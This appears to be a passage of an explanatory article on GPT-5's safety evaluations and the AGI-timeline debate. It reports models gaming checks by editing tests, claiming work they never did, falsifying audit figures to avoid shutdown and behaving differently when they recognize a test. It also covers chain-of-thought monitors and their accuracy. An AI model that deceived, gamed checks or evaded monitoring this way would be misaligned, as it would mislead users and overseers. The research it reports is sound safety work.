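A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. To measure hallucinations in ordinary use, OpenAI gave its models prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic and had another model check the factual claims in their answers against the web. The share of claims with an error was 65% lower for GPT-5 thinking than for o3, and 26% lower for GPT-5 main, the model most people got, than for GPT-4o.

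The grader agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors the humans had missed. A grader that is wrong a quarter of the time would not measure the exact error rate well, but it can still compare two models if it errs in the same way on both.

GPT-5 thinking improved much less on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access. OpenAI published the shares of correct and wrong answers. The last column is the remainder, which should be the share of questions the model declined to answer.

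| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |

GPT-5 thinking answered hardly more questions correctly than o3. It gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it sometimes left questions unanswered instead of guessing. The mini model did this much more often, leaving half the questions unanswered and cutting its wrong answers by about two-thirds.

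Web search explains only part of the difference between the two results. A model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have memorized it, but GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 even with search turned off, on two public sets of prompts that ask for long answers such as biographies.

The type of question probably matters more. In a long answer, the model can leave out facts it is unsure of, but a SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact, so a model that doesn't know it must guess or decline. OpenAI had also concentrated its training on open-ended questions. The 65% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how GPT-5 thinking compared with o3 in ChatGPT, but a poor one for software that asks the model for specific facts without giving it a search tool.

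The fast model's small gain on SimpleQA didn't last. After the October update, OpenAI measured 44% correct and 52% wrong, exactly GPT-4o's scores.

### Training the model to admit failure

OpenAI uses "deception" for an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model intended to mislead anyone. Reinforcement learning can cause the problem when graders make mistakes. If a grader rewards a false claim that a task is finished, the model becomes more likely to make such claims. o3's answers sometimes described actions it hadn't taken or work it hadn't done.

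To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool the model needed, such as the web browser, or made it return errors. In a third group, OpenAI removed something essential from the request, such as the image the user was asking about.

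OpenAI then compared GPT-5 thinking with o3 on four tests.

| Test | GPT-5 thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, coding tasks with an obstacle | 17% | 47% |
| Deceptive answers, browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
| Deceptive answers, questions about a missing image | 9% | 87% |
| Unanswerable questions left unanswered (AbstentionBench) | 53% | 44% |

The improvement is largest where the test most resembles the training. OpenAI trained the model on requests with the image removed, then tested it on questions about charts with the images removed. GPT-5 thinking gained only nine points on AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and badly posed questions by outside researchers that is less like the training. It still tried to answer nearly half of the questions it should not have answered. The training clearly fixed the faults it targeted, which is useful because users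 do run into broken tools and missing attachments. There is much less evidence that it made the model more honest in general.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), an outside coding test, gave mixed results. It changed the automated checks in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the checks or writing code that recognizes them. On one set of realistic tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3 49%, although the prompt told them to stop and report any flawed check. When the researchers added a formal way to flag the task for a human, the rates fell to 9% and 12%. The flag probably caused most of the drop, because o3 improved nearly as much as GPT-5 without GPT-5's training.

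GPT-5 looked better on simpler tasks. With loose instructions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. Under strict instructions to report flawed checks, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%.

### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI also looked for deception in ordinary use. It used an automated monitor to check the chains of thought behind a large sample of answers to typical ChatGPT conversations and find answers that didn't match the reasoning. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of those from a nearly final version of GPT-5 thinking.

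On a test set, the monitor caught 84% of deceptive conversations (its recall), and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive (its precision). Precision may be lower in real traffic, where deception is rare, because even a low rate of false alarms among the many honest answers can produce a large share of the flags. OpenAI makes the same point about its mental health figures and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

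Suppose that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. If *t* is the true share of deceptive answers, the share it flags is

0.84 × *t* + 0.01 × (1 − *t*).

Setting this equal to 2.1% gives a true rate of about 1.3% for GPT-5 thinking, and setting it equal to 4.8% gives about 4.6% for o3. The correction lowers GPT-5 thinking's rate from a little under half of o3's to less than a third. The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption. With no false alarms the true rates would be 2.5% and 5.7%, and with a 2% false-alarm rate they would be 0.1% and 3.4%. GPT-5 thinking has the lower rate in all three cases, provided the monitor is equally accurate on both models.

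GPT-5 thinking did worse than o3 in one category, leaving out sources that its system message required, though there was often no relevant source to cite. When OpenAI later reran its deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added tests for two behaviors it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmation, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

The method can't be used on GPT-5 main, which has no chain of thought to read. OpenAI acknowledged that models without one may also deceive users and are much harder to check. Its claim of less deception is therefore based only on GPT-5 thinking.

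Monitoring also depends on the chain of thought being informative. In April 2026 OpenAI added two results about this to the system card. In 24 test environments, a monitor could infer more about GPT-5 thinking's behavior from its reasoning than it could for o3, and monitors given the reasoning did far better than those given only actions and final answers. GPT-5 thinking was also about as bad as o3 at following instructions about what to write in its chain of thought, which is reassuring because a model that can't easily control its reasoning text is less able to hide anything there.

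### Apollo Research and evaluation awareness

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, examined GPT-5 thinking before release. It ran 26 evaluations, with more than 4,600 samples, that gave the model a reason to act covertly. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 thinking acted covertly in about 4% of samples and o3 in 8%. The helpful-only version, which had no safety training, did so in 28%.

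In one evaluation, the model must report measurements to an auditor, and accurate figures could get the organization it works for shut down. GPT-5 thinking falsified the figures 3.4% of the time when it was given a goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service. The rate rose to 20.7% when the system message also said that this was its only goal and sole measure of success. The model often cited that wording as its justification.

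Apollo Research later published its own analysis with stricter grading, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. The overall rates fall to 2.5% for GPT-5 and 5.1% for o3, so GPT-5 still deceived about half as often. The exception was with the auditor, where o3 was almost always honest and falsified figures in only 1% of samples even with the strongly worded goal, while GPT-5 sometimes invented elaborate excuses. In one case, GPT-5 made up a backup refrigerator and reported its temperature.

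These rates are hard to interpret because GPT-5 often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model may behave worse when it doesn't expect to be graded. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 reasoned about how the task would be graded or which behavior would earn a reward in 48% of samples, and that it recognized a test of its honesty or ethics in 14%.

The system card reported that GPT-5 thinking showed less awareness of being tested in the samples where it acted covertly, and took this as evidence that the model behaved better when it noticed the test. Apollo withdrew that reading after its second analysis. The pattern came from differences between the test environments, some of which produced a lot of awareness and little deception. Within a single environment, awareness and covert action were usually unrelated, and in the one exception the model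 was more likely to act covertly when it had recognized the test.

That is inconclusive, because Apollo could count only the cases where GPT-5 wrote that it suspected a test, and the model may have suspected one without writing it down. Apollo said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its evaluations than in real use. It proposed to test this directly by making the same environment look more or less like a test, or by adding thoughts about being tested to the model's reasoning and removing them.

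## What GPT-5 did to forecasts of human-level AI

Because OpenAI had promised a large step forward, many people treated GPT-5 as a test of how soon AI would match humans at most intellectual work. AI that can do this is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and forecasters call their estimates of when it will arrive "timelines".

### Expectations and launch scores

The name GPT-5 alone raised expectations. GPT-4 had been a large advance on GPT-3, and OpenAI had historically trained each numbered generation with about 100 times more computing power than the last, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI raised expectations further at the launch by speaking several times of its progress toward AGI or superintelligence, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted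 in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025).

GPT-5's best-known launch score was 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test that gives a model a real code repository and a description of a fault, then runs hidden checks on the model's fix. OpenAI used 477 of the test's tasks. The score was a record for OpenAI but behind the fastest forecasts. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread by the LessWrong user tdo, pointed out that matching *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, required a score of 85% by the end of August. The best score had been about 64% when the scenario came out.

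GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released a month earlier, scored 16%.

The results most relevant to AGI attracted less notice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, and OpenAI rated GPT-5 thinking below "High" on this. The model improved modestly on the company's self-improvement tests, but the slightly older ChatGPT agent still led on two of the six. In the hardest test, models had to find the causes of 20 problems from the original code and logs. Each problem had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5 thinking had the highest score, 2%, which is less than the 5% a model would earn by reliably solving one problem.

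### METR's evaluation

METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 thinking before its release. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

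*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

OpenAI reported a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 thinking (METR's own page lists 2 hours 17 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 thinking ran from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. Because that range included o3's estimate, the size of the improvement was quite uncertain.

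GPT-5's reliability fell slowly as tasks got longer. According to tdo, it could do 25-minute tasks 80% of the time, up from 20 minutes for the best earlier models. Together the two horizons imply that *b* is about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace two hours of an employee's work. The people METR timed were new to each project, and someone who already knew the code would probably have been faster. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

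METR thought GPT-5 thinking was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to be able to copy itself and operate outside human control, or to seriously mislead its developers about its abilities or sabotage their work. METR thought these conclusions would still hold after one more improvement as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5.

These judgments relied partly on assurances from OpenAI. OpenAI told METR that it hadn't artificially suppressed the model's abilities or trained it to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence or technique that would overturn the results. METR also had an automated monitor read the reasoning from 789 runs. It found no clear sign that the model was underperforming on purpose, although METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that monitoring detected many cases of cheating. Like Apollo Research, METR found that GPT-5 sometimes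 recognized that it was being tested.

METR also criticized the timing of the assessment. A model that could sabotage research or speed it up dangerously would pose a risk as soon as OpenAI's staff began to use it, and thieves could steal it before release. If METR had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed. It wanted developers to assess these risks before or during training, with a margin for further progress.

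The margin remained for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model and the next one METR reported on in this series. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and called the model a low-risk increment. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it.

### The argument over a slowdown

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, saw GPT-5 as a failure of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling, meaning training with ever more computing power and data. He told the Financial Times that the model was a "central icon" of that approach. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for The New Yorker, thought progress was slowing. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the narrower complaint to the Financial Times that people had expected "something totally new" and hadn't got it.

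This view spread quickly in Washington. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, said that many people there who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. The Financial Times cited analysts who thought that officials no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to selling American chips and models abroad. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-5 had changed their minds. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already described the AI race as a contest for market share, so Mowshowitz saw the launch as a convenient talking point for an existing policy.

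Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had overhyped GPT-5 and that the step from o3 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he thought the broken router, the loss of GPT-4o and the choice of name had kept people from seeing that the models were good. In his view, many people had judged the system by its fast model, when GPT-5 thinking was the better guide to what AI could do. They had also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 without counting the progress made by the models in between.

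The policy writer Dean Ball made the last point more strongly, arguing that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On his account, most of the leap expected of GPT-5 had already happened in models with other names.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI had barely advanced in two years, but a weaker one to the claim that progress was slowing in the summer of 2025. The start of a slowdown would look like the small step from o3 to GPT-5, so telling whether progress was slowing requires measuring its rate.

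In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Progress was therefore faster than usual. But Greenblatt had thought even faster progress plausible, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, and GPT-5's horizon was only a little over two hours.

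He also suspected that o3 had given 2025 a one-time boost. GPT-5's horizon is consistent with this. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3 with a horizon 1.5 times as long, which works out to one doubling every 193 days, close to the older pace.

Greenblatt therefore lengthened his timelines, based on evidence from the whole year and not just GPT-5. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. He still expected horizons to keep doubling about every 170 days for the next two years.

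### Why GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling

Marcus's argument depends on the assumption that OpenAI used much more computing power to train GPT-5 than to train earlier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that OpenAI had probably used less than it did for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025.

Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, it learns to use what it knows. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. The new reasoning methods made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

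Epoch AI illustrates this with rough costs. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a model could match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could then spend more on post-training to surpass GPT-4.5, still at a much lower total cost. These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

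OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the computing power for experiments, and that competition pushed it to release something sooner. Altman's explanation, which Mowshowitz quotes, was a shortage of chips. He said OpenAI could have built another giant model but couldn't have served it to everyone who wanted it.

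GPT-5's modest gains are therefore weak evidence of what a much larger training run would have achieved. GPT-4.5 is better evidence for Marcus's view. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably began it as an attempt at GPT-5, and a model trained with less computing power soon beat it at coding and search. Greenblatt also took OpenAI's choice as some evidence that the company saw weak returns from more pretraining. Such weak returns would count against scaling up pretraining, but the returns from post-training remained strong.

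Epoch AI predicted that the exception wouldn't last. Post-training was growing so fast, it argued, that it would soon take up a large share of total training compute, and further growth would then require bigger budgets. Epoch AI therefore expected that GPT-6 would probably need more computing power than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released models under the GPT-6 name in the fall of 2026, but the forecast can't be judged by the name alone, since GPT-5 had shown that a higher version number doesn't always mean more computing power.

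Anthropic, a rival company, provides some related evidence. Its Mythos model, released in 2026, was reportedly about five times as large as its predecessors. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin says Mythos brought six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's own index of abilities, after which the old pace resumed. He thinks the new pretraining run explains the jump. If so, larger training runs still improved models' abilities.

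### What the next fifteen months showed

The forecasts of a general slowdown did badly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

As a rough check, the 27 hours in METR's update is 11.8 times GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or about 3.6 doublings. Over the 15.5 months between GPT-5's release and the update, that is one doubling every 4.3 months. The table shows how long GPT-5's horizon would have become over the same period at each of the rates Greenblatt discussed.

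| Doubling time | Horizon by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 210 days, the long-run average | 11 hours |
| 185 days, the rate in 2024 | 13 hours |
| 170 days, Greenblatt's forecast | 16 hours |
| 135 days, the rate in 2025 | 26 hours |

METR's figure is closest to the last row. The fast pace of 2025 seems to have continued. Greenblatt's forecast was too low, though much closer than a prediction of stagnation.

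This calculation is approximate, mainly because METR used different tasks for the two measurements. It had added longer and harder tasks because it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the older set. The starting point, GPT-5's horizon, is also uncertain. Across its confidence interval, the doubling time could be between 3.3 and 6 months, though even 6 months is shorter than the long-run average. The model with the 27-hour horizon came out before METR published its measurement, so the true interval is shorter than 15.5 months and the doubling time is somewhat shorter than 4.3 months.

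Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so early models' horizons could rise through that range easily. GPT-5's 50% horizon was already above 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain the growth since then.

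Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose even more. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, compared with GPT-5's 9.9%.

The skeptics have a better case on work that a computer can't easily score. For its update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers.

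Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. At 80% reliability, the time horizons projected from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the METR side from a broader index of abilities, so the exact ratios are uncertain. A gap that large is still hard to dismiss, and it fits METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. It is a strong objection to reading a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of a researcher's work, but it doesn't support the claim that progress stalled with GPT-5.

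AI has also begun to affect the speed of AI research, the first of the dangers METR considered in 2025. According to Newsroom America, a METR study in November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That is far below the tenfold speedup METR had used as its threshold for GPT-5, but it is a large effect for a technology that scored 2% on OpenAI's research problems fifteen months earlier.

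### How forecasters changed their minds again

Pessimism about AI lasted only a few months after GPT-5. Wiblin describes October 2025 as a low point, when many people found AI agents too unreliable to use and the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them slop. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 changed the mood, and by December programmers were giving it whole projects. Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

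Wiblin thinks opinion changed more abruptly than the technology did, and that GPT-5 was on trend even though the public saw it as a flop. Epoch AI's combined index of 40 benchmarks had been rising two to three times faster since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so progress had sped up when people concluded it was slowing.

Forecasters then began to worry that they had been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called that much too conservative, because METR had just measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it was measured on harder tasks. She may have overcorrected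 in March, much as others had after GPT-5.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) put the median time to AGI at three years. It predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still equals about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

Wiblin's timelines shortened by about a year between January and July. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

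Wiblin still thought AGI might not arrive until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows how much of a researcher's job AI must master before it can improve itself without human help, or whether training on checkable tasks also teaches the judgment that messier work requires. He pointed to a café in Stockholm that an AI had managed for two months. It had hired baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it had also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

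Current models may also lack some ability that today's methods can't easily teach, such as original insight. Even full automation might not speed up research as much as people expect, because the experiments would still need chips. Wiblin thought a company that replaced all its research staff with AI might progress only twice as fast, or might progress ten or twenty times as fast.
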